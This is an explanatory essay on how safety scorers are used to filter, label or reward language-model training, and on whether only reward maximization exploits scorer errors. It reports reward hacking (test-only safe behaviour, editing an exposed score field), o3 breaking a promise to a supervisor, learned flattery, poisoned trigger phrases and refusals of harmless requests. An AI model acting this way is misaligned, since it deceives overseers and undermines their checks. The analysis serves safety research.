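# Safety signals as filters, labels and rewards: does only maximization exploit their flaws?

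## What are the ways to use a safety signal in training?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The companies that build these models want to keep them from producing harmful text, such as insults, threats and instructions for crimes. To do this, they rely on safety signals, which are judgments by people or software of how safe a text or an action is. Developers can use a safety signal to remove bad training text, to label training text, to find or write better text for the model to copy, or to reward the model for its own outputs. Every safety signal is sometimes wrong. Some researchers hold that these mistakes become a serious danger only when the signal is used as a reward, because a model trained to get high scores will learn to produce outputs that the signal rates too highly. Others think the other uses have the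 same problem to a lesser degree.

### How a model learns, and where a score comes in

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. After billions of these steps, the model imitates its training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model also imitates the falsehoods, offensive comments and private information in that text. Pretraining maximizes the probability of the training text without regard to its safety, unless developers add a safety signal.

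Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These steps then repeat with the updated model.

A scorer is the program or model that produces the safety signal. When its output is used as a reward, people call the scorer a reward model. A scorer is always a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what its users want, and its output is right in most cases but wrong in some.

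Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where toxicity roughly means rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found it used to filter training data, supply labels and grade finished models. The service will end on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

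The service sometimes flags harmless text and misses harmful text. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also report that the service read only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention.

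### Four uses of one scorer

The simplest use is filtering, or training only on texts whose score passes a threshold. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran Perspective over C4, a large collection of web pages, removed every document above a chosen toxicity score, and trained models on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Perspective scores only text that already exists here, so nothing the model later writes can change which pages are kept. A false alarm deletes a harmless page, so the model never learns from it. Hartmann and colleagues stress that this loss is uneven, since Perspective flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content too often. A miss leaves a harmful page in the training set, and the model learns to imitate it along with the others. For example, a page whose abuse begins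 after character 501 would pass unless somebody had split it up first.

Developers who do not want to lose text can label it instead and train on all of it, a method called conditional training. Korbak and colleagues split documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier closely related to Perspective because its training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions. They put a "good" control token before each sentence whose score passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the others, then pretrained the model on all the sentences. To get clean text, the user starts the model off with the "good" token, and it continues with the kind of text that followed that token in training. As with filtering, the classifier scores a fixed body of text that the model did not produce. A false alarm does less damage than in filtering in one respect, because the sentence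 stays in the training data, though with the wrong label. A miss teaches the model that "good" text sometimes contains insults.

In a variant described in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a warning token through unsafe passages but not safe ones. When the trained model generated text, their software compared several possible continuations at each step and dropped the half for which the model gave the warning token the highest probability. The training data was still fixed, but they also used the model's learned version of the safety signal to select among its own outputs.

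Developers can also use a signal to produce imitation targets, which are texts they find, select or rewrite for the model to reproduce. In the same paper, the scorer rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 in an explanatory, educational style, and turned text with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. The model in training again has no influence on which texts the scorer rates. But a false alarm can now teach the model to refuse harmless requests, because a harmless page that wrongly scores 4 becomes a dialogue in which the assistant refuses one. Harmful text that the scorer misses is not rewritten. Maini and colleagues took the higher of two scorers' ratings, accepting more false alarms in order to miss less unsafe text. If the candidate texts come from the model in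 training, however, its outputs do affect what it learns from next.

That feedback is built into the last use, reward maximization, which changes a model so that its own outputs score higher on average. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used Perspective directly as the reward model. The language model continued a prompt, and its reward was 1 minus the toxicity score of the continuation. Each update changes what the model writes in the next round, and so changes the text that Perspective scores. Perspective was trained on human comments from web forums, and Welbl and colleagues warn that a classifier like this is working outside its training domain when it judges a model's text.

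If a safety signal with both of the errors described earlier is used as a reward, a reply containing the Hindi insult gets 0.90, while a harmless sentence about being gay gets much less. If the model ever produces the insult, the update makes it more probable, so the next round contains more such replies, which are rewarded again. The false alarm trains the model to avoid the subject of being gay. In a filter, each error would have affected only the pages where it occurred.

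Developers today combine these uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of a language model's pretraining text, then training a separate safety model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model learned to copy the safety model's behavior.

### Measuring how far training has gone

On-policy training uses scores of the model's own fresh outputs, while offline training uses a fixed set of scored examples. Many people also call training "on-policy" when the outputs come from a slightly earlier version of the same model, according to the *Definitions & Background* chapter of Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning can be offline. Korbak and colleagues also tried two offline methods, which give high-scoring sentences in the existing pretraining text more weight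 than low-scoring ones. A score can therefore serve as a reward even if the model never writes anything for the scorer to judge, so any claim about "rewards" has to specify whether the training is on-policy or offline.

Researchers measure how far a model has moved using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which expresses the shift from one probability distribution to another in units called nats. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. Welbl's strictest filter kept 22% of the documents, so each remaining document became about 4.5 times as probable, and the logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5 nats. The fraction kept is one way to express selection strength, with a smaller fraction meaning stronger selection. Having a model write 1,000 answers and keeping only the one with the best score is a much stronger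 selection, at about 6 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n sampling with on-policy reinforcement learning to see what happens to real quality as a proxy score climbs. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human ratings and trained smaller reward models on its scores. The large model supplied the gold score, a more trusted measure that the training under test does not try to raise. As they pushed up a small model's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is overoptimization, and it happened under both procedures, even though best-of-n sampling never alters the model. They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n for a similar gain, so equal KL divergence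 does not mean that the two procedures optimize the proxy score equally hard.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an overoptimized model does improve at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy was never quite the right target. A gold score is also an imperfect check. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about the same experiments, notes that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, which may be the larger part of the problem. Toxicity research has often lacked even an imperfect check of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when Perspective both filtered the data and graded the result, its errors went unnoticed in both steps.

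### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the law covers. The basketball examples come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

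- Regressional: choosing a high proxy value also chooses for error in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse at it than the best player, who is 6′3″.
- Extremal: very high proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: somebody raises the proxy by a route that leaves the goal alone. A person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill, and takes up basketball; the skill (here the proxy) may improve, but the height does not.
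- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, adapts to the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, so filtering is exposed to both. A data filter works like the regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, which keeps every state of the world whose proxy value is above some threshold. Regressional failure is fairly benign, since a higher score still means a better text on average, just not by as much as the score suggests. Extremal failure depends on how extreme the selected texts are, and a filter can only select texts that are already in the collection.

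Causal failure requires an intervention. Garrabrant observes that it goes away when one only samples cases that already have a high proxy value. Filtering and labelling don't intervene, because they leave each text unchanged. Rewriting changes the text, and it may improve a page's score without making the page safer, for example by adding a disclaimer at the top. Reward maximization also intervenes, by changing the process that writes the text.

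Only the adversarial variant needs an optimizer that responds to the proxy. That optimizer could be people who know how a filter works and write web pages to get past it, but the usual example is a model under reinforcement learning. Roger Dearnaley's essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025) classes reinforcement learning as adversarial Goodhart for this reason. The category fits only loosely, because Manheim and Garrabrant have in mind an agent with different goals, and a rule for updating a model has no goals. One critic of the scheme, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, finds "adversarial" too broad to be a very useful category and doubts that the regressional kind is what Goodhart meant at all. If the critic is right about the second point, one can say that filtering is not subject to Goodhart's law and still admit that every filter passes some bad text.

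### Having errors and moving toward them

People often conflate whether a safety signal has errors with whether training creates adversarial pressure, a tendency to move the model toward outputs that the scorer overrates. Knowing whether the signal has errors is not enough to tell whether training creates this pressure.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model never quite meets its objective because it has limited capacity, learns from a finite sample, and stops training short of the optimum. Even a perfect fit would leave the gap between the objective as written and what its designers meant. The argument covers every kind of machine learning, so it applies to training on filtered or labelled data too. In the paper's account, these small errors lead to serious failure only under strong optimization, and nobody can tell in advance how much optimization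 is too much.

Suppose that one web page in 1,000 is harmful but a scorer rates it as perfectly safe. A filter that keeps 22% of all pages can raise the share of such pages to about one in 220 at most, because it can only remove the pages around them. Reward maximization has no such ceiling, even with the same scorer and error rate. If overrated outputs receive higher rewards than accurately rated ones, their share can keep growing as long as training continues and nothing constrains the model. Testing whether real training behaves this way would require using one scorer both as a filter and as a reward, then checking the results against a gold score that neither procedure optimizes.

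## Why might only maximization set a model against its scorer?

In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a May 2025 forum post about the safety pretraining paper by Maini and colleagues, Roger Dearnaley argued that maximization poses a special danger. He was writing about inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its developers chose rather than another goal that also scored well in training. Dearnaley thinks developers could mostly solve this problem by giving up reinforcement learning as a safety method and instead putting labelled examples of good and bad behavior into pretraining. Korbak's and Maini's teams had both found that safety data works better in pretraining than in later fine-tuning. But Maini's team did not compare its method with reinforcement learning, as Dearnaley acknowledged in the comments, so his case against rewards rests on an argument about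 how each kind of training responds to a scorer's mistakes.

### The learner and the rater

Dearnaley describes reinforcement learning as a contest between two systems. Training teaches the learner to get good ratings, and the rater has to be accurate enough that good behavior is the only way to get them. If some bad output earns a higher rating than it deserves, he expects the learner to end up producing it, unless exploiting the error is harder than behaving well. Ratings that are correct almost everywhere don't help much against this pressure.

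He doubts that anyone can make a good enough rater for the most advanced models. People are expensive and make mistakes, and a model can win them over with flattery. An automatic rater would need to be much smarter than the learner to leave no errors it could exploit, and nobody can build something much smarter than the best model they have. He thinks tasks like writing mathematical proofs may be an exception, because a program can check the result, but he sees no equivalent for good behavior.

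In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that leaving things out of the reward or ignoring fine distinctions usually fails to produce such a proxy. Raising a hackable proxy can lower the true reward, but in any particular training run the two may still rise together.

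When a model is trained to predict data, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 1% of the examples show bad behavior. A model that gives bad behavior a probability of 1% has an average penalty of 0.056 nats. At 10% the penalty is 0.127, and at 0.1% it is 0.070, so training pushes the probability back toward 1% from either side. Suppose instead that the model is trained to maximize the score from a rater that gives good replies 0.8 and, by mistake, gives bad ones 0.9. The average reward is 0.801 when 1% of the replies are bad, and it rises with the share of bad replies, reaching 0.9 when all of them are bad.

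This is why Dearnaley expects data that is 99% good to produce behavior that is about 99% good, provided the model is capable enough to fit the data and the situation resembles the training examples. A prompt can also shift the result. Even 90% doesn't discourage him, because engineers know how to build reliable systems from less reliable parts, for example by having several models vote. If three models each behaved well 90% of the time and failed independently, a majority would behave well about 97% of the time. But models trained on the same labelled data would probably fail on many of the same cases, including the ones the scorer got wrong, and voting does not help with those.

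### Who chooses the text that gets scored

Dearnaley ranks methods by how much control the learner has over the text being scored. On-policy reinforcement learning ranks worst because the learner's outputs can drift into a region where the scorer is badly wrong, even one far from where they started. The scorer therefore has to be accurate on anything the learner might write. It also has to be fast, and people cannot help with hard cases.

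In his view, offline reinforcement learning is less dangerous because the learner can exploit only errors within the fixed set of scored examples. But the model still learns to favor whatever scored best, and when people later use it, its outputs may go further in that direction than any of the scored examples did.

He considers labelled pretraining the safest, because the model learns to reproduce a distribution rather than maximize a score. Labelling a dataset takes nearly the same work as scoring one for offline reinforcement learning, so the extra safety should require little additional work from developers. A prompt can still lead the model into situations unlike its training data, but the training doesn't push it towards them.

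The advantage of a fixed set depends on how accurate the scorer is on that set. Perspective's errors on Hindi insults and African-American English occur in ordinary text, even when no model is optimized against the scorer.

### A label for "good enough"

In the comments, Dearnaley proposed a training method based on the ranking. A developer would convert the rater they would have used for reinforcement learning into a classifier that labels examples as good enough or not good enough. They would run it over a large set of examples that resemble the behavior they want, then use the labels for conditional training. Dearnaley claims that the resulting model will be functionally equivalent to the one reinforcement learning would have produced, and that developers will find its behavior easier to predict from the training set.

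He relates the idea to satisficing, which means accepting anything above a threshold instead of looking for the best. If the threshold is 0.7, an honest reply that scores 0.75 and a manipulative one that the rater wrongly scores 0.99 get the same label. The model learns to produce each about as often as it appears among the good examples. If the score were used as a reward, training would reinforce the manipulative reply more strongly.

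The recipe needs examples of the behavior the developer wants. The web has plenty of examples of polite conversation, but it is much less clear where to find examples of things people have not done yet.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

One commenter replied that Dearnaley makes reinforcement learning sound worse than it is. The model has no direct access to the reward, which only makes some of its outputs more probable. By default the model doesn't plan how to get a high score, though the commenter conceded that a sufficiently intelligent and self-aware model might start to, given enough training.

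Alex Turner had made the same point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods, which work this way. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the parts of its network that recognize trash, seek it out and put it away, but doesn't necessarily make the agent value the reward itself.

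This corrects Dearnaley's wording more than his conclusion. He describes a learner that searches for errors and exploits them with enthusiasm, but training can move a model toward overrated outputs even if nothing in the model represents a scorer. Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of replies and has an internal number for each reply that sets its probability. On average, the simplest policy-gradient method changes that number in proportion to the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the average reward is 0.7, this product is 0.05 for a good reply with a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.8. It is only 0.0002 for a bad reply that the model produces once in 1,000 times and the rater overrates at 0.9. The product grows as the bad reply becomes more common, so that reply can come to dominate in time. But a reply that the model never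 produces gets no reinforcement, so Dearnaley goes too far when he expects training to find almost any exploitable error.

Models do find some of a scorer's flaws without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games, each with a loophole. A model could get a higher reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, by overstating how sure it was of its answers, by copying text to raise its score on an automatic metric, or by changing a score field that the designers had left exposed. Models often learned these tricks. Sometimes their ordinary task scores stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the exploitation.

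Turner's point is also less reassuring for models that have learned what a grader is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) agree that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, but they tested whether beliefs about the grader affect what a model does. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

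A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the invented grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before any of this fine-tuning, the late version already broke the promise about as often as it later did when the grader rewarded completion, so the documents mainly made it honest when honesty appeared to be rewarded. The test cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. The result still matters for Dearnaley's argument, because a model that reasons about its grader might infer an error in the grader that it would never have found by chance.

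Dearnaley replied to the commenter that reinforcing existing behavior isn't safe either. A pretrained model has learned deceit and power-seeking from people, and reinforcement could strengthen those. He added that reinforcement learning can obviously produce new behavior, since the game-playing program AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from scratch with no other kind of training.

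### Flaws that imitation passes on

The same commenter disputed the 99% figure. A model's outputs match its training data only if nobody has tampered with the data and nobody conditions the model with a prompt, and an attacker who plants a few documents can have influence far out of proportion to their number. Even a perfect predictor would have this weakness. Suppose the bad 1% of the data always follows one unusual phrase found nowhere else. The model will reproduce the overall distribution exactly but behave badly every time somebody types the phrase. Dearnaley had not known about such attacks but found them plausible. He advised against using odd prompts if you want predictable behavior. A developer who releases a model to the public can't follow that advice, because the users write the prompts.

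Seth Herd, another participant, doubted that the choice of algorithm matters much if developers use it for the same purpose. If they train a model to imitate the kind of replies that people approve of, some of those replies will be flattering. Herd thinks the model could then learn to agree with people and flatter them, much as it would if human approval were the reward.

Suppose 10% of candidate replies flatter the user, and raters approve 90% of the flattering replies but only 60% of the others. About 14% of the approved replies are then flattering, so a model that imitates them will flatter more than the original text did. Herd is right that the flaw gets in, but under imitation the rate of flattery should stay near 14%, whereas a model rewarded for approval does best by flattering everyone. That 14% holds only in situations like those in the training data, however. If the model has learned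 flattery as an aim, as Herd fears, the frequency of flattery in the data does not determine how it will behave in new situations.

The experiments with loopholes partly support each side. Models picked up exploits through ordinary supervised learning on the outputs of a model that had learned them through reinforcement learning. In several cases, however, the exploits persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them. This is evidence that the two kinds of training differ in how long an exploit lasts, but Dearnaley's argument is mostly about how a model acquires one.

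### Plans that resemble nothing in the data

Another objection concerned the labels. Maini and colleagues used the model's learned warning token to discard dangerous continuations as it wrote. A commenter asked what happens when an AI considers a plan that nobody has thought of before and that resembles neither the tagged nor the untagged examples.

Dearnaley answered that things are either harmful or they are not, and that a large language model should extrapolate the distinction better than a simple classifier. He conceded that the model will sometimes fail, as people do when they have too little evidence. He proposed teaching caution by including many examples in pretraining of AIs that treat a very unfamiliar course of action as harmful until somebody shows otherwise.

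The commenter doubted that harm is a fixed property of an action. Suppose an AI emails a politician to argue for peace. This might be acceptable from an AI of roughly human ability. A much more capable AI might send the same email because it foresees that the email will put the politician off the idea or distract them from other work. The text is identical in both cases, so a label based on the text alone can't reflect the difference. The commenter suggested giving the labeller information about the AI's abilities, if they are known, and noted that neither pretraining paper had tried this.

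This is a serious gap, but a reward model that scored the same email would have it too, and reinforcement learning would then increase the probability of whatever the reward model overrated. Dearnaley can fairly say that labels are no worse here. However, his remedy will make a model of little use for inventing things, because the model will avoid whatever is unfamiliar.

### Abilities that nobody can demonstrate

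Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, was not much concerned about whether the language models of May 2025 were aligned, because they could not do things like think up a new business, found it and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Developers will keep trying until they have an AI that can, and Byrnes expects them to need reinforcement learning to get there. If he is right, "don't use reinforcement learning" amounts to "don't build such an AI", and calling that a solution to inner alignment would be misleading.

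Dearnaley asked what the flaw in his recipe was. Either a model trained on "good enough" labels would fail to match one trained with rewards, or developers could not produce some of the labelled data without reinforcement learning. Byrnes chose the second, arguing that if a business plan is supposed to be unlike anything before it, developers have no similar plans to label.

Byrnes argued that people manage this because the human brain uses a form of reinforcement learning. Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded, so he did not learn by starting millions of companies and being rewarded for the successful ones. On Byrnes's account, the brain marks each idea as motivating or not as it occurs, which adds up to something like a billion judgments over a lifetime. Nobody could label an AI's thoughts by hand on that scale, and an outsider could not understand many of them.

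Byrnes also made up a variant of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could make a computer superhuman at it without reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that one could take a chess engine from before 2017, change the rule, slightly lower the value of those two pieces, and rely on the engine's search to find good moves. Byrnes accepted this and suggested that a variant of Go would have made the point better. The exchange narrows his claim, because hand-built search is another way to get good examples of something nobody has done.

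For the business case, Dearnaley imagined a record of everything that a successful founder thought, wrote and did over several years. Developers could tag the parts that fall short of how an aligned AI should act, add comments on what would have been better, and train on the result. Byrnes replied that no such record can exist, since people have too many thoughts and don't have most of them in English. Dearnaley agreed that the record was impractical, but thought the alternative was no easier, because training an AI founder by reinforcement learning would require an accurate simulation of a company with its employees, customers and competitors. He expected developers to build assistants for executives first and learn from their use, or to build a model so capable that it could run a company without specific training.

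He also restated his position more narrowly, claiming that nobody can reliably use reinforcement learning to align a model smarter than its overseers. He accepted that reinforcement learning may be easier for some abilities, and was unsure whether it is ever strictly necessary. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* gives academic support to the other half of his view, arguing that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. The paper does not settle Byrnes's question of whether imitation can supply the abilities that developers want.

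Developers still use reinforcement learning for both purposes. Anthropic aligns its Claude models with synthetic documents, supervised examples of good answers to hard questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. It found that all three reduced misbehavior in unfamiliar test scenarios designed to tempt the model. Most of those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they do not show what would happen with a model far smarter than its raters.

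Even the narrower position has a problem if Byrnes is right about abilities. If a developer used the safety signal only for labels and then trained the model with rewards for completing tasks, the task grader's errors would matter for safety too. The run that Højmark and colleagues studied included no safety training, but o3 still came to give more weight to a grader's apparent wishes than to a promise.

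To support the recipe, Dearnaley would need to pick an ability that developers now get from reinforcement learning, find examples of it elsewhere, and show that a model trained on the labelled examples does as well with fewer overrated outputs. The examples could not simply come from a model trained with rewards, since they might contain that model's exploits. Byrnes would need to find an ability for which no other source of examples exists, whether people, search programs or models that generalize from easier tasks. That would prove that developers need reinforcement learning, but using a flawed scorer to label examples might still be safer wherever labels are enough.

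## Is conditioning on a high score a weak form of maximization?

Dearnaley's case depends on a contrast between learning a distribution and maximizing a score. A model trained on filtered text learns a conditional distribution, which is the mix of texts from the original collection that passed the filter. Reward maximization leads to other distributions, and comparing the formulas supports only part of the contrast. A filter usually spreads a scorer's errors much less than a maximizer does, but a strict enough filter spreads them as much as any maximizer, and reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty can spread them less than a filter.

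### Four distributions from one scorer

Let the base distribution p(x) be the probability of text x before the safety signal is used, and let R(x) be the score of x. The base distribution is the mix of texts in the collection for a filter, and the distribution of texts the original model writes for reinforcement learning. To compare the methods, suppose these two distributions are the same and every training process works perfectly.

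A filter with threshold t keeps the texts for which R(x) ≥ t. Together these have some probability q under the base distribution. The filter sets the probability of every other text to zero and scales up the rest equally, so that they add up to 1:

p(x | R ≥ t) = p(x) / q if R(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

If one passing text was ten times as common as another before filtering, it is still ten times as common afterwards.

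The goal of pure reward maximization is to find the distribution over texts with the highest average score. An average can't exceed the highest individual score, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the top-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Even with a perfect scorer, the model would always give the single best text, which would make it useless for most purposes. The paper lists cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation where training for reward made a model's output less fluent and less varied.

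For this reason developers usually charge the model for moving away from where it started. If π is the new model's distribution, they maximize

(average of R(x) under π) − β · KL(π, p),

where β is the price, in units of score, of each nat of KL divergence. The best π is

π\*(x) = p(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and rearrange it to get R(x) = β·log(π\*(x)/p(x)) + β·log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so nothing beats π\*. Under this formula, the odds between two texts change by a factor of exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores.

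Best-of-n sampling draws n texts from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the text x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, x is kept when all n draws score no higher than x but not all of them score lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens with probability F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

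| Method | Probability of text x | Becomes pure maximization as |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | p(x)/q if x passes, otherwise 0 | the threshold rises to the top score |
| Best-of-n | F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ | n grows |
| KL-penalized reward | p(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z | β falls to zero |
| Pure maximization | 1 for the top-scoring text, otherwise 0 | – |

The methods in the middle two rows are more similar than they look. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a version of best-of-n in which the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution. After converting scores to ranks, they compared it with the KL-penalized optimum that has the same average score. Their KL divergences from the base model differed by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore get almost the same result as ideal penalized reinforcement learning by choosing the highest-scoring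 sample, without training the model.

### Reinforcement learning as updating on evidence

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by how strongly the evidence supports it, then rescales the results to give the posterior. Here the original model is the prior, and exp(R(x)/β) is how strongly the evidence supports x. Discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again is also a standard way to draw from a posterior. Korbak's (2024) thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats pretraining with control tokens as another way of conditioning a model on what people prefer.

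Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that "reinforcement learning" is a misleading name for the penalized method. Maximizing reward without the penalty ruins the text, while some methods that fit a target distribution without maximizing a reward do about as well as the penalized method. They conclude that the penalized method works because of the penalty. If they are right, Dearnaley's distinction between learning a distribution and maximizing a score also divides reinforcement learning methods, and the one developers commonly use for language models counts as learning a distribution, the approach he favors.

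That conclusion explains why the text stays fluent and varied, but it does not guarantee protection from the scorer's mistakes, because a posterior is only as reliable as its evidence. Choosing β means deciding how much to trust the scorer, and at a very low β, a tiny difference in score counts as overwhelming evidence. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) uses the same formula and finds that it can amplify a reward's errors when the reward does not match true quality.

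The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which real training seldom reaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance also acts as a kind of KL penalty, but expresses doubt that the proof covers that case. The formula therefore describes what tends to happen, and a particular model may differ from it.

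### The ceiling on a filter

A filter either removes a text or divides its probability by q, so no text can become more than 1/q times as probable as before. The same limit applies to any group of texts, including all the texts that the scorer overrates. However badly the scorer works, reading a random text from the filtered collection does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as reading one from the original collection.

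A filter that keeps a fraction q of the texts makes each remaining text 1/q times as probable, so the filtered distribution's KL divergence from the original is log(1/q) nats. Keeping half the texts gives a divergence of 0.7 nats and can at most double the share of flawed ones, while keeping 1% gives 4.6 nats and can multiply that share by up to 100.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had based a proposal for safer AI agents, called quantilizers, on this bound. A quantilizer takes actions from a base distribution, such as what a person might do in the same situation, ranks them by how useful they seem, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A data filter is a quantilizer for texts. Under the guarantee summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution,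 and picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. If no action may become more than 1/q times as probable as in the base distribution, the average score is highest when the top-ranked actions get that full increase and the rest are never picked.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices. An agent that picks from the top 10% twice in a row can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as probable, whereas one that ranks whole pairs and picks from the top 10% of those can make it only 10 times as probable. Software that writes a ten-sentence text and keeps only the better half of the candidates for each sentence can make a particular text up to 1,024 times as probable. Another weakness, which MIRI mentions, is that ordinary actions sometimes have very good or very bad results.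 Limiting how much worse things can get gives little protection if the base distribution is already dangerous.

The bound also limits only how much more common something can become, not how much rarer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the part that the score measures and a part that it misses. If the missing part can only lower performance, a quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the score can also underrate good actions, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer. A safety filter with false alarms has this problem. It can make abusive pages at most 1/q times as common, but it can remove every page on a harmless subject.

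Carey tested the idea on three simple video games and simulations in which the score was a poor guide to real performance. A simulated hopping robot, for example, was scored on how far it leaned forward. The quantilizers were small networks trained to imitate only the best-scoring recordings of people playing, so in effect they learned from filtered data. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning achieved a high score but poor real performance, and the quantilizers performed better. Only one quantilizer, trained on the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping runs, clearly beat networks that imitated all the recordings. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did slightly worse than plain imitation, so filtering avoided the exploits but gained little from the score.

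Best-of-n similarly can make a text at most n times as probable, because a text can be chosen only if it is among the n draws. Researchers had long taken its KL divergence to be log(n) − (n−1)/n nats, which gives the figure of about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper limit. If a model has two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and best-of-n can't exceed that however many samples it draws.

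For KL-penalized training, the ceiling depends on β and on the range of the scores. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no text can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it was before training. At β = 1 that is about 2.7, below the ceiling of 3 for a filter that keeps a third of its texts. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000.

### One flawed text in a million

Suppose every ordinary text scores 0.99 and a single flawed text, with a one-in-a-million probability, scores 1.0. The flawed text might be an insult the scorer fails to recognize.

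A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes everything, so the flawed text still has a probability of one in a million. A threshold of 0.995 passes only the flawed text, so its probability rises to 1. This millionfold increase matches the ceiling of 1/q, since q is now one in a million.

If somebody draws a million samples and keeps the highest-scoring one, the flawed text is selected whenever it appears. The chance that it never appears is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so it is selected about 63% of the time.

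Under the KL penalty, the odds of the flawed text are its original odds times exp(0.01/β). The odds become even when this factor equals a million, at a β of about 0.0007.

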